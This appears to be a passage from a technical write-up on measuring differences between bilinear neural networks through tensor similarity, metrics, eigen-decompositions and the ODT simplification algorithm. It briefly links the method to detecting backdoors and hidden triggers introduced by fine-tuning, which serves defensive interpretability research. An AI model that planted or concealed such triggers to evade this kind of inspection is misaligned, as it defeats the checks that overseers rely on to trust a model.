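Depth also affects the similarity score. If a second layer squares the output of both networks in the example, the inner products are squared too, and the similarity falls from 0.979 to 0.958. Squaring once more lowers it to 0.917, although the networks still differ by the same single weight. A similarity of 0.95 therefore suggests a larger change in a shallow network than in a deep one, so comparing scores across architectures is risky.

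For layers with H inputs and r hidden units, most of the computation is in the four products, each of which needs about r²H multiplications. For one layer of the children's-story model, with H = 512 and r = 2,048, the whole step takes about 12 billion multiplications, or well under a second on a modern graphics processor. The largest matrices it uses have 2,048² entries, or 4.2 million, about 3% of the number in that layer's full weight tensor. Total time grows in proportion to the number of layers.

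The saving comes partly from never multiplying L, R and D together. Dooms and colleagues' algorithm for simplifying a trained network uses each layer's full three-index tensor. For layers of width h, its running time grows as h⁴ and its memory use as h³, and they identify memory as the main bottleneck for wide models. With L, R and D kept separate, time grows as h³ and memory as h² if r grows in proportion to h.

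### Weighting the coefficients by Gaussian inputs

The plain inner product compares the coefficients of two networks. It would be easier to interpret if it also depended on their outputs over some set of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore propose a Gaussian metric, which makes the inner product of two tensors equal to the average product of the two networks' outputs when each input coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

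For one bilinear layer with a single output, the derivation takes a few lines. Let A and B be symmetric interaction matrices. Then

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = Σ Aᵢⱼ Bₖₗ E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ]

where E is the average over inputs. The average of a product of four Gaussian variables follows from Isserlis' theorem, for which Munthe-Kaas, Verdier and Vilmart (2025), in *A short proof of Isserlis' theorem*, give a recent proof. It says that for Gaussian variables with mean zero, the average of a product is a sum over all ways of splitting the variables into pairs, where each pair contributes its covariance. Four variables can be paired in three ways, and *Topics in Gaussian Wiener chaos expansion* (2026) writes this case out:

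E[x₁x₂x₃x₄] = E[x₁x₂]E[x₃x₄] + E[x₁x₃]E[x₂x₄] + E[x₁x₄]E[x₂x₃]

Here E[xᵢxⱼ] is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. In the sum above, the pairing (i, j), (k, l) therefore leaves only the diagonal entries of A and B, and gives tr A tr B. The pairing (i, k), (j, l) gives Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ, and (i, l), (j, k) gives Σ AᵢⱼBⱼᵢ. Because the matrices are symmetric, both of these equal tr(AB). The result is

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2 tr(AB) + tr A tr B

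Let A be the 2 × 2 identity matrix and B the matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0, so the outputs are x₁² + x₂² and x₁². The plain inner product is tr(AB) = 1, and the plain cosine is 1/√2 = 0.707. Under the Gaussian metric, the inner product is 2 + 2 = 4, the squared norms are 4 + 4 = 8 and 2 + 1 = 3, and the cosine is 4/√24 = 0.816.

The average output of xᵀAx under these inputs is tr A, so tr A tr B is the product of the two averages, and 2 tr(AB) is the covariance of the outputs. For a single layer without a constant input, the plain cosine is therefore the correlation between the two outputs under Gaussian inputs, while the Gaussian cosine also reflects how similar their averages are. For example, x₁² and x₂² are independent, so their plain cosine is 0, but their Gaussian cosine is 1/3 because both average 1.

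For one layer, the Gaussian version costs almost nothing extra. Without the factor ½, the recursion already gives 2 tr(AB), and the trace of an interaction matrix is just Σₕ (uᵀD)ₕ (lₕ·rₕ). Deeper networks are another matter. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive a general formula for polynomials of degree n,

E[⟨A(x), B(x)⟩] = Σₘ cₘ ⟨τᵐA, τᵐB⟩

where τᵐ contracts m pairs of a tensor's own input indices with each other, and

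cₘ = C(n, 2m)² · ((2m − 1)!!)² · (n − 2m)!

Here C(n, 2m) is the number of ways to choose 2m of n indices, and !! multiplies every second number, as in 5!! = 5 · 3 · 1, with (−1)!! defined as 1. For n = 2 the coefficients are 2 and 1, as above. For a two-layer network, n = 4 and the coefficients are 24, 72 and 9, which add up to 105, the number of ways to pair eight indices. A three-layer network has 2,027,025 pairings.

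Many of those pairings join inputs from different branches of the tree, and a calculation that passes one small matrix from layer to layer cannot include them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' recursion contains no trace terms. For deep networks it computes a layer-wise version of the plain inner product, so the equality between tensor similarity and expected output similarity under Gaussian inputs does not apply to its result. For the products x₁x₂ · x₃x₄ and x₁x₃ · x₂x₄ from the previous section, the recursion gives 0, while the Gaussian value is 1. One could estimate the Gaussian value by running both networks on random inputs, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

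### The constant input

The derivation also assumes that every input coordinate is random, so applying the formula to an enlarged interaction matrix treats the constant 1 as another Gaussian variable.

If two networks compute f = 1 and g = x₁², the enlarged matrix for f has a single 1 in the constant-times-constant position, and the one for g has a single 1 in the x₁-times-x₁ position. The plain cosine of these matrices is therefore 0. The formula gives an inner product of 1 and squared norms of 3, so its cosine is 1/3. But f is constant, so E[f²] is 1 rather than 3. The other averages are E[fg] = E[x₁²] = 1 and E[g²] = E[x₁⁴] = 3, which makes the true cosine 1/√3 ≈ 0.577.

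A correct formula is easy to write. If one network computes a + bᵀx + xᵀQx and the other a′ + b′ᵀx + xᵀQ′x, with Q and Q′ symmetric, then

E[fg] = (a + tr Q)(a′ + tr Q′) + b·b′ + 2 tr(QQ′)

The terms that mix linear with constant or quadratic parts vanish, because the average of an odd number of Gaussian factors is zero.

The effect of giving the constant the wrong weight depends on the network. The digit classifiers that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use to study forgetting and backdoors have no biases, so the mistake cannot arise there. In the house-number model of Dooms and colleagues, interactions with the constant dominate the first two layers, so the mistake could change the score considerably.

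### What "data-free" means

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe tensor similarity as data-free, which is true in the sense that the calculation uses no recorded inputs. But the choice of metric determines how much each coefficient counts, and choosing the Gaussian metric amounts to choosing a population of inputs.

For exact equality the choice hardly matters, because the guarantee about a score of 1 holds for any positive-definite metric (one that gives every nonzero symmetrised tensor a positive norm). Every score below 1, however, depends on the metric. The same two polynomials from above, x₁² + x₂² and x₁², get very different scores:

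| Inputs | Cosine |
|---|---|
| None (plain metric) | 0.707 |
| Independent Gaussians with variance 1 | 0.816 |
| Each coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal chance | 1 |
| Gaussians, with x₂ spread ten times as widely as x₁ | 0.342 |

The third row is 1 because both outputs are constant on such inputs. These inputs are too restricted to give a positive-definite metric, so the guarantee about equality does not hold.

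The measured similarity also depends on the units of the input. Suppose x is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and two networks compute 1 + x² and 1 − x². Their plain cosine is 0. If brightness instead runs from 0 to 255, both networks need quadratic coefficients 65,025 times smaller to give the same outputs, and the cosine rises to almost exactly 1. The Gaussian metric also depends on the units, because a Gaussian with variance 1 covers only nearly black pixels on the new scale.

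The choice of metric can determine which output appears to have changed more. Suppose fine-tuning adds 2x₁x₂ to one output and 1.2x₁² to another. The squared norms of these changes are 2 and 1.44 under the plain metric, so the first output changed more. Under the Gaussian metric they are 4 and 4.32, so the second output changed more. Both answers are valid, and the average squared change is larger for the second output if the inputs are Gaussian. A ranking of outputs by the size of their change therefore needs a stated metric, and if two outputs are close, a second metric is worth checking.

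*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) studies how one polynomial network learns to imitate another, which involves the average product of their outputs over a distribution of inputs. For polynomials whose terms all have degree d, the paper shows that this average depends on the distribution only through its moments of order 2d, which are the averages of products of 2d coordinates. A single bilinear layer has degree 2, so only the fourth moments matter. Output similarity on a dataset is therefore tensor similarity with a metric built from the dataset's moments.

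Arjevani and colleagues also prove that no distribution of inputs reproduces the plain inner product when d is 2 or more. The plain metric is therefore not a neutral average over all possible inputs. For independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1 that need not be Gaussian, they obtain

2 tr(AB) + tr A tr B + (μ₄ − 3) Σᵢ AᵢᵢBᵢᵢ

where μ₄ is the average of x⁴, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Distributions with heavier tails give extra weight to squares of single coordinates, and flatter ones give them less.

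Comparing outputs on enough varied inputs determines the whole polynomial. For a layer with 512 input dimensions and no constant, 131,328 input vectors in general position are enough, so two such layers that agree on all of them agree everywhere. Real data is rarely in general position. If a corner pixel is black in every image of a dataset, those images can't determine the coefficients that involve it, and a difference in those coefficients doesn't affect output similarity on the dataset. The Gaussian metric has the advantage of giving weight to every coefficient, including those that have no effect on the available data.

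That is also the main objection to the method. A commenter argued online that for language models, a disproportionate share of the measured difference would come from how the networks behave on random strings. Almost all possible sequences of words are meaningless, so two models could respond identically to every real sentence and still get a low similarity score. The commenter considered this a fundamentally hard problem rather than a flaw specific to this method. Riggs replied that showing differences on random strings is a feature, and that anyone who disagrees can choose M to reflect the covariance matrix of a dataset.

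Both halves of the reply are reasonable, but they serve different aims. Somebody searching for a hidden trigger wants wide coverage, since the trigger may well be a meaningless string. Somebody asking how fine-tuning changed ordinary behaviour does not. Using a dataset's covariance Σ is straightforward for one layer. The recursion starts from Σ instead of the identity matrix, and the Gaussian formula becomes

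2 tr(AΣBΣ) + tr(AΣ) tr(BΣ)

Using the covariance matrix Σ makes the measurement partly dependent on data again. If the data never vary along a direction, every coefficient that involves it drops out, along with any trigger that uses only such directions. Adding a small multiple of the identity to Σ would keep these coefficients, but someone has to choose the multiple. Σ also contains only second moments, which determine the fourth moments only if the data are Gaussian, and text data are not.

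### A test with nine input distributions

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how far tensor similarity differs from output similarity when inputs are not Gaussian. They used a small task, identifying which of four numbers is the second largest. They trained one-layer bilinear networks without biases on nine input distributions, with five random starts for each, and saved 14 checkpoints from each run. They then measured the tensor similarity and the cosine between outputs for pairs of checkpoints, and computed the correlation between the two.

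The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions. These included flat, heavy-tailed and two-peaked distributions, one in which three quarters of the numbers were zero, one with correlated inputs, and one consisting of the orderings of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the first three numbers were Gaussian and the fourth was always −10.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the exception to unused weights. The number −10 is practically never the second largest of the four, so the networks learn never to choose it, and a substantial part of their weights doesn't affect the result but still counts toward tensor similarity. The scale of the fourth input probably also contributes. With x₄ fixed at −10, a coefficient on x₄² affects the output 100 times as much as it would if x₄ were 1, while the metric treats x₄ as varying around zero like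 the other inputs.

The eight good results are encouraging but cover an easy case. With four inputs, each output has only ten coefficients, and most of the distributions draw the four numbers independently, whereas neighbouring pixels or words depend strongly on each other. A high correlation shows that the two scores rise and fall together, not that they are equal, and it is easier to reach when the checkpoints range from untrained to fully trained. Many of the networks also never learned the task. Accuracy passed 90% for only three of the distributions, including the one with the −10, and stalled at about 50% for five others and 39% for the one with many zeros. The main reason is that a bilinear layer without a constant input gives the same output for x and −x, although negating the numbers reverses their order.

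The failure in the ninth case can be corrected if the fixed input is known. Substituting −10 for x₄ turns each output into a polynomial in three Gaussian variables that includes linear and constant terms. The formula for networks with a constant input then gives the exact average product of the outputs.

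## Dividing the difference among outputs, inputs, layers and units

The norm of Δ measures how much two networks differ, but not where. To locate the difference, we can divide Δ among outputs, input directions, hidden units or layers. Outputs and inputs mean the same thing in both networks, but units and layers depend on the particular way each network represents its function.

The published work also covers these four divisions unevenly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divided differences among outputs, and Pearce and colleagues decomposed single models into input directions. The formulas for units and layers come from the same algebra, but nobody seems to have tested them on trained networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to the components that cause them.

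### Outputs

Fixing the output index k of a weight tensor leaves a slice, which holds the coefficients of that output alone. In a single bilinear layer, a slice is the interaction matrix of one output. The squared norm of Δ is a sum over its slices,

‖Δ‖² = Σₖ ‖Δₖ‖²

so output k has the share ‖Δₖ‖²/‖Δ‖². The shares add up to 1 under both the plain and the Gaussian metric, because neither mixes outputs. They also cost nothing extra. When the layer-by-layer recursion compares Δ with itself, the squared norms of the slices are the diagonal entries of the final matrix G.

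Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead use slice similarity, the cosine between the two networks' slices for the same output. This can rank outputs differently from their shares of ‖Δ‖². Suppose one output changes from 10x₁² to 10x₁² + 2x₁x₂, and another from 0.1x₁² to 0.1x₂². The first output accounts for 99% of ‖Δ‖², yet its slice similarity is still 0.99. The second accounts for only 1%, but its slice similarity is 0 because its old and new functions have no terms in common. Shares are better for finding which scores change most, while slice similarity is better for detecting when a small output computes a different function.

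Dividing Δ among a classifier's outputs requires first subtracting the average slice from every slice, because the softmax that turns scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between scores. Without this correction, if fine-tuning adds the same polynomial to all ten scores of a digit classifier, each output gets a tenth of Δ even though no probability changes. The subtraction also spreads other changes slightly across the outputs. If only the score for the digit 3 gains 2x₁x₂, that output's share falls from 100% to 90%, and the other nine get about 1% each.

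The split also requires perpendicular output directions. The directions for individual scores are perpendicular, but features from a sparse autoencoder usually overlap, so one change can be counted several times. Pearce and colleagues corrected for this overlap within a single model by rebuilding the weight tensor from the output features with a pseudo-inverse, a generalised matrix inverse.

A difference tensor Δ can also be used to test a third network. The cosine between that network and Δ, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call tensor diff similarity, is hard to interpret on its own. If Δ = 2x₁x₂, a network that computes x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − x₂² contains all of Δ but scores only 0.71, because its other terms lower the cosine. The original network of the running example, x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − x₂², scores 0.83 before any fine-tuning because it already has an x₁x₂ term. It is safer to track the score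 during training, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do, or to compare one change with another.

### Input directions

Once we have chosen an output, or a direction u that combines several, we can ask which input patterns the change responds to. For a single layer, Pearce and colleagues answer this with the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix. Any symmetric matrix Q can be written as

Q = Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ, so that xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢᵀx)²

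where the eigenvectors vᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the eigenvalues λᵢ are ordinary numbers. Each term measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, squares the result and adds or subtracts it. The terms don't interact, and the ones with the largest eigenvalues (ignoring sign) give the best approximation to Q with that number of terms.

In classifiers of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the eigenvalues mattered. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors matched its top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two matched its lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

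They also decomposed a difference within a single model, the classifier with the hidden target image, by subtracting the interaction matrix for "false" from the one for "true". One large positive eigenvalue remained, and its eigenvector was enough to do the task. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web summary of the work, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) note that the same subtraction works for any two features, because a sum of symmetric matrices is symmetric. It also works for two models with the same inputs.

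A small case shows why it helps to subtract before decomposing. Let the base model compute x₁² − x₂² and the tuned model x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − x₂²:

```
base:  [ 1   0 ]     tuned:  [ 1   1 ]     Δ:  [ 0   1 ]
       [ 0  -1 ]             [ 1  -1 ]         [ 1   0 ]
```

The base model has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and its eigenvectors lie along the x₁ and x₂ axes. The tuned model has eigenvalues 1.41 and −1.41, and both eigenvectors have turned by 22.5 degrees. Its decomposition is

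1.41(0.92x₁ + 0.38x₂)² − 1.41(0.38x₁ − 0.92x₂)²

The difference tensor contains only the term 2x₁x₂, but someone comparing the two lists of eigenvectors would conclude that every pattern in the model had changed in both direction and strength.

The problem is worse when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. Adding 0.02x₁x₂ to 1.01x₁² + x₂² changes the polynomial by about 1% of its norm, but rotates both eigenvectors by 32 degrees. Subtracting the polynomials before computing eigenvectors gives 0.02x₁x₂, whatever the eigenvalues of the base model.

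Δ can also be simple when both models are complex. Low-rank fine-tuning, a common way to save memory, restricts the update of a weight matrix to a small rank s. If it updates only L, the change in any interaction matrix has rank at most 2s, so at most 2s eigenvectors describe it completely, even if each model's own matrix requires hundreds.

The eigenvalues of Δ also bound the difference between the two models' outputs along u, which test inputs alone cannot do. For inputs of length 1, these outputs can differ by at most the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and the matching eigenvector of length 1 reaches this limit. In the example, the limit is 1, and the input (0.71, 0.71) reaches it.

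Even so, reading eigenvectors takes some care. The change 2x₁x₂ is a single product, but its decomposition has two terms:

2x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

Any hidden unit that multiplies two different directions l and r produces one positive and one negative eigenvalue, (l·r ± ‖l‖‖r‖)/2. They are equal and opposite when l and r are perpendicular. So it is worth checking whether a positive and a negative eigenvalue come from the same product. The negation feature in the children's-story model has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Together, their terms form a product of two directions about 92 degrees apart, which fits the description of the feature as an AND of negation and sentiment. Pearce and colleagues report that these two terms alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's activation when the feature was active, so they explain much of its behaviour but not all of it.

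A change in a linear term also appears as a pair of eigenvectors. If one input is a constant 1, adding 2x₁ to an output gives the eigenvalues 1 and −1, and both eigenvectors mix x₁ with the constant. Separating the linear and constant terms from the quadratic ones before decomposing avoids this.

A more basic limit is that eigenvectors must be perpendicular, while the patterns a model uses need not be. If fine-tuning adds (aᵀx)² + (bᵀx)², where a and b are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, the eigenvectors lie along a + b and a − b rather than along the learned patterns a and b. Pearce and colleagues expect this to limit interpretation when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest decomposing the weight tensor with sparse dictionary methods instead.

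The eigenvectors of Δ also depend on the units of the input, because rescaling a pixel changes which directions are perpendicular. The numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues stay the same (Sylvester's law of inertia). If a dataset's covariance matrix Σ is available, we can decompose Σ^½ΔΣ^½ instead, which weights directions by how much the data vary along them. Both models must also use the same input coordinates. Separately trained classifiers usually begin with different linear maps from pixels to an internal space, so we have to multiply those maps into L and R before subtracting.

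### When no output direction is given

By contrast, a low-rank update to D may change an interaction matrix in every input direction, but an update of rank s changes at most s independent output directions. These directions rarely correspond to single outputs, so looking at slices one by one can hide how simple the change is.

For one model, Pearce and colleagues find the main output directions with a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD). They flatten the weight tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, and then apply an ordinary singular value decomposition. For a difference this gives

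Δ = Σᵢ σᵢ u⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊗ Q⁽ⁱ⁾

where ⊗ is the outer product. Each u⁽ⁱ⁾ is an output direction, and each Q⁽ⁱ⁾ is an interaction matrix that can be decomposed into eigenvectors as before. The squares of the singular values σᵢ add up to ‖Δ‖².

Suppose fine-tuning adds 2x₁x₂ to the score for the digit 3 and subtracts it from the score for the digit 8. HOSVD gives one nonzero singular value for the output mode, with the direction "3 minus 8", so it identifies a single change. Dividing the difference by output would assign half to each score and make it look like two changes.

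There is a cheaper route to the same directions. The final matrix G of the recursion, with Δ compared to itself, contains the inner products of all pairs of slices. Its eigenvectors are the directions u⁽ⁱ⁾ and its eigenvalues are the σᵢ². In the example, the part of G for 3 and 8 is

```
[  2  -2 ]
[ -2   2 ]
```

with eigenvalues 4 and 0. This works for deep networks too, with the recursion's layer-wise symmetrisation, and never requires the flattened tensor. A classifier with ten outputs needs only a 10 × 10 matrix.

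In a digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues found that the most important output direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. The next direction separated digits by the slant of their top stroke. They judged these directions no easier to interpret than the individual digits, but expected the method to be more useful for models with many outputs. This seems likely to hold for differences between models too, since a language model has thousands of output scores and fine-tuning may change many of them together.

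### Hidden units

Since a layer's weight tensor has one term per hidden unit, the difference between two layers is also a sum over units, Δ = Σₕ Δₕ, where Δₕ is the tuned unit's symmetrised term minus the original unit's. If a unit exists in only one network, the missing term is zero. A natural definition of the unit's share is

share(h) = ⟨Δₕ, Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²

The shares add up to 1, but individual shares can be negative or greater than 1. Reordering, rescaling or swapping doesn't change them, as long as we still match the right units. If fine-tuning adds one unit that computes 10x₁x₂ and another that computes −8x₁x₂, their shares are 5 and −4. Such large values are a sign that the units mostly cancel each other out.

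The main difficulty is that the function does not determine the units. Take the same base and tuned models as before, and let the base layer have one unit for x₁² and one for −x₂². The tuned layer could compute its function in at least three ways:

| Tuned layer | Share of unit 1 | Share of unit 2 | Share of unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both units and adds a third that computes 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
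| Uses two squares, one along each eigenvector | 1/2 | 1/2 | none |
| Computes everything as one product in unit 1 and turns unit 2 off | 1 | 0 | none |

The total difference is 2x₁x₂ in each case, and the three tuned layers give the same output for every input. The shares correctly describe the changes in the weights, since different units did change. They do not identify which unit holds the new behaviour, because the function alone does not determine this.

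One way to measure a unit's contribution is to put its original version back and see how much of the difference disappears. When units overlap, testing them one at a time counts the overlap twice. In the first layer of the table, removing the third unit removes all of the difference. But the units in the layer with two squares overlap, and restoring either one alone removes 71% of ‖Δ‖², so the two effects add up to 141%.

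*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for single models and argues that the meaningful parts of a computation are functional rather than architectural. An analysis that divides a model by its architecture cannot capture a mechanism that spans several parts or occupies only a fraction of one. Unit shares still show where training changed the weights of a fine-tuned copy. They are much less informative for networks from different random starts, because there is no natural way to match the units.

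In a deep network, the formula applies only to the last bilinear layer, where Δ is a simple sum over units. Later layers multiply the values of earlier units together, so the effect of changing one layer depends on changes in the others.

### Layers

The smallest example has one input, x, and two weights, a in the first layer and b in the second. Its output is y = b(ax)². Training changes a from 1 to 2 and b from 1 to 3, so the output goes from x² to 12x² and the coefficient of x² rises by 11.

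To divide the 11 between the layers, we can replace them one at a time. If we start with the first layer, the coefficient goes from 1 to 4 and then to 12. If we start with the second, it goes from 1 to 3 and then to 12.

| Order of replacement | First layer accounts for | Second layer accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, then second | 3 | 8 |
| Second layer, then first | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

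Each order accounts for the whole change, but the first layer's share is three times as large in one order as in the other. Changing a alone adds 3, changing b alone adds 2, and the remaining 6 is an interaction that appears only when both change. The shares depend on the order because whichever layer is changed last gets all 6.

The same problem arises with forecasts made by banks. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) calls such a sequence of replacements a walk. It recommends averaging each part's contribution over all possible orders, which gives the part's Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Here the average divides the interaction equally, so the layers get 3 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 3 = 5.

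*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) applies the same rule to changes in probability distributions, and lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies. The parts must add up to the whole, parts with identical effects must get equal amounts, and a part that never has an effect must get nothing. When two quantities are added, each part's amount for the sum must also equal the sum of its amounts for the two. The unit shares ⟨Δₕ, Δ⟩/‖Δ‖² are also Shapley values. We get them by adding the units' changes one at a time, tracking the squared norm of the sum, and dividing the resulting Shapley values by ‖Δ‖².

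For real networks, we would build hybrids that take some layers from one network and the rest from the other. Replacing a layer changes the weight tensor, and we would score the layer by the inner product of that change with Δ. The recursion can compute these inner products without writing out any tensor. A network with L layers has 2ᴸ hybrids, so three layers give 8 and twelve give 4,096. For much deeper networks, we would need to use a random sample of the orders in which layers can be replaced.

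Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the result still depends on what we count as one part. When we unfold the small network into a tree, the first layer appears twice, since the output is b · a · a · x². If we treat the two copies of a as separate parts and average over all six orders, they get 6.33 together, instead of 6, and b gets 4.67. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes a similar criticism of a method that applies Shapley values layer by layer. For the product x₁x₂x₃ with all inputs equal to 1, each input should get a third. But if the network first multiplies x₂ by x₃ and then the result by x₁, the layer-by-layer method gives x₁ a half and the others a quarter each.

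Gauge freedom between layers causes a more serious problem. Suppose two networks compute b(ax)², where a is the first layer's weight and b is the second's. One has a = 1 and b = 4, and the other has a = 2 and b = 1. Both compute 4x², so Δ is zero. Yet replacing the first layer adds either 12x² or 3x², depending on the order, and replacing the second subtracts the same amount. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders, so it assigns +7.5x² to the first layer and −7.5x² to the second. These contributions are large even though the difference is zero because the hybrid networks compute functions that neither original network computes.

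We could remove this freedom by fixing the scale of the first layer, say at a = 1. The two networks for 4x² then have identical weights, and both layers contribute zero. But the original example now goes from a = 1, b = 1 to a = 1, b = 12, so the second layer accounts for all 11. The first layer's share of the same change is therefore 0, 3, 6, 6.33 or 9, depending on the convention.

For a fine-tuned copy, the original weights provide a common reference, and skip connections help keep the layers in a common basis. A layer's contribution then has a fairly clear meaning, namely the average effect of undoing or applying that layer's update. For separately trained networks, a hybrid joins layers that were not trained to work together, so dividing the difference among them has little meaning. Gauderis and colleagues go further and call depth an implementation choice, because one can flatten a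 computation that spans several layers into one layer or spread it over more.

### The ODT algorithm

We can attribute a difference to hidden directions between layers instead of to whole layers. This requires ranking the directions by their effect on the entire network, which Dooms and colleagues do with an algorithm called ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation).

Ranking a layer's outputs by importance requires the weights of later layers as well as its own. Suppose a first layer computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂², and the next layer computes y₁² + 0.01y₂². The outputs look equally important from the first layer's weights alone, but y₂ barely matters because the next layer multiplies its square by 0.01. ODT accounts for this by passing through the network twice.

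Orthogonalisation goes from input to output. The algorithm flattens each layer's weight tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. It then factors this matrix into a product RQ, where the rows of Q are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1). Q becomes the new layer. R moves into the next layer, where it acts on both inputs, because that layer takes two copies of the previous layer's output. The network still computes the same function, but every layer is now orthonormal except the final linear map, which holds the scale of the whole network.

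Diagonalisation goes back from output to input. It begins with the final linear map U and the matrix Γ = UᵀU, which records how strongly each pair of hidden directions affects the outputs. For each layer below, it computes a new matrix

Γ′ⱼₖ = Σₐᵦₘ Qₐⱼₘ Γₐᵦ Qᵦₖₘ

Here Q is the layer's orthonormal tensor, a and b label its outputs, j and k label one of its inputs, and m labels the other input, which is summed over. All other branches of the tree cancel because their layers are orthonormal, so each junction needs only one small matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the new hidden directions, and each eigenvalue is the part of the network's squared norm that passes through that direction. In the example above, the eigenvalues are 1 for y₁ and 0.0001 for y₂.

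Truncation removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues and shrinks the layers on either side. A three-layer network has 15 junctions once we unfold it into a tree. If the directions removed at each junction carry at most ε²/15 of the squared norm, the weight tensor changes by at most a fraction ε of its norm. This bounds the error in the coefficients, but Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the training loss to future work.

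Applied to the house-number model, ODT let them discard about 90% of the dimensions with only a small drop in accuracy, and the first 70% with none. They also compared the effective dimension, a count that gives weak directions less weight, with the result of a singular value decomposition of each layer on its own:

| Junction | Each layer on its own | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial linear map | 83.4 | 2.1 |
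| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The gap is large because most of what the layers could pass on has little effect later. The smallest values are partly due to the constant input, which dominates the early layers. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 at every junction, and Dooms and colleagues suspect this reflects the dataset's complexity.

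A direction's norm is only a rough guide to its importance for the task. As the researchers removed more directions, the loss did not rise steadily but dipped at around 90%. They are unsure why, but mention the possibility that the weakest directions hold accidental correlations, which do harm when only some of them remain. All these results come from one model.

### Applying ODT to a difference

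ODT works on any stack of bilinear layers, including the double-width one whose weight tensor is Δ. If A is the base network and B the tuned one, this combined network is

```
first layer:    L = [ L_A ]         R = [ R_A ]         D = [ D_A   0  ]
                    [ L_B ]             [ R_B ]             [  0   D_B ]

later layers:   L = [ L_A   0  ]    R = [ R_A   0  ]    D = [ D_A   0  ]
                    [  0   L_B ]        [  0   R_B ]        [  0   D_B ]

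final map:      U = [ -U_A   U_B ]
```

The zeros keep the two halves separate until the final map.

This construction is standard for tensors stored as trees. In *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format*, Grasedyck and Löbbert (2017) add two such tensors by placing their outermost matrices side by side and arranging the inner tensors in blocks. This requires no arithmetic, but each width in the result is the sum of the two original widths, so they recommend truncating the result if many additions follow. Their truncation method belongs to the same family as ODT, which Dooms and colleagues based on earlier work on tree-structured tensors.

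Truncation matters because much of the doubled width is duplication. *On Algorithms for and Computing with the Tensor Ring Decomposition* (2018) gives a simple check for a related format, in which the small tensors form a ring. Adding a tensor to itself doubles the width, and compressing the sum restores the original width if that width was already as small as possible.

When ODT is applied to the difference between two networks, the parts they share can disappear. Suppose both networks compute y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂² in the first layer. In the second, A computes y₁² + y₂² and B computes y₁² + 3y₂². The combined network for B − A has four hidden values, but two are copies, so orthogonalisation reduces them to two. Diagonalisation gives y₂ the eigenvalue 4 and y₁ the eigenvalue 0, because both networks use y₁ in the same way. Truncation then removes y₁, leaving a network that computes 2y₂².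 Running ODT on A and B separately would keep both y₁ and y₂ in each.

Simplifying two networks before subtracting them is also risky. A truncation that changes each network by 1% of its norm could erase a fine-tuning update that amounts to 0.1% of that norm. If the truncation is applied to Δ instead, the 1% is relative to the size of the update.

This would extend the analysis of input directions to deep networks, where no single interaction matrix describes an output. The input directions that ODT ranks highest at the first junction contribute most to the difference. For a single layer with one output, these directions are the eigenvectors of Δ, ranked by their squared eigenvalues.

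Doubling the width makes the calculation 16 times slower and increases its memory use eightfold. At the width of the house-number model, the full tensor of one layer would grow from 17 million to 134 million entries, or about half a gigabyte in single precision. That is manageable for two networks, but not for dozens of checkpoints combined in this way. *Adaptive Randomized Tensor Train Rounding using Khatri-Rao Products* (2025) notes that the computation needed to compress a sum of tensors stored as chains grows with the cube of the number of terms, or with the square if the method uses random projections. As with the norm of Δ, the calculation needs higher precision when one network is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other.

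No published study appears to have applied ODT to the difference between two networks, so it is unknown whether real differences have as few effective dimensions as the house-number model. At any junction, the difference needs at most as many dimensions as the two networks need together. Two networks trained from different random starts may well come close to that limit.

ODT has two predictable weaknesses. First, it symmetrises each layer separately, so two networks that compute the same function but group their products differently still leave a nonzero Δ, and ODT would rank directions for a functional difference that doesn't exist. Second, the directions it finds usually mix many hidden values from both networks. Gauderis and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which methods free to restructure a whole network can find more natural parts, but those parts need not correspond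 to any of the original components. ODT could therefore show that a difference passes through three directions after the second layer without identifying any particular units there.

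## Locating differences from activations

Researchers who compare large language models usually start from activations, because exact polynomial algebra doesn't apply to networks that contain softmax or swish. Most of this work, known as model diffing, compares a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself.

### Subtracting activations

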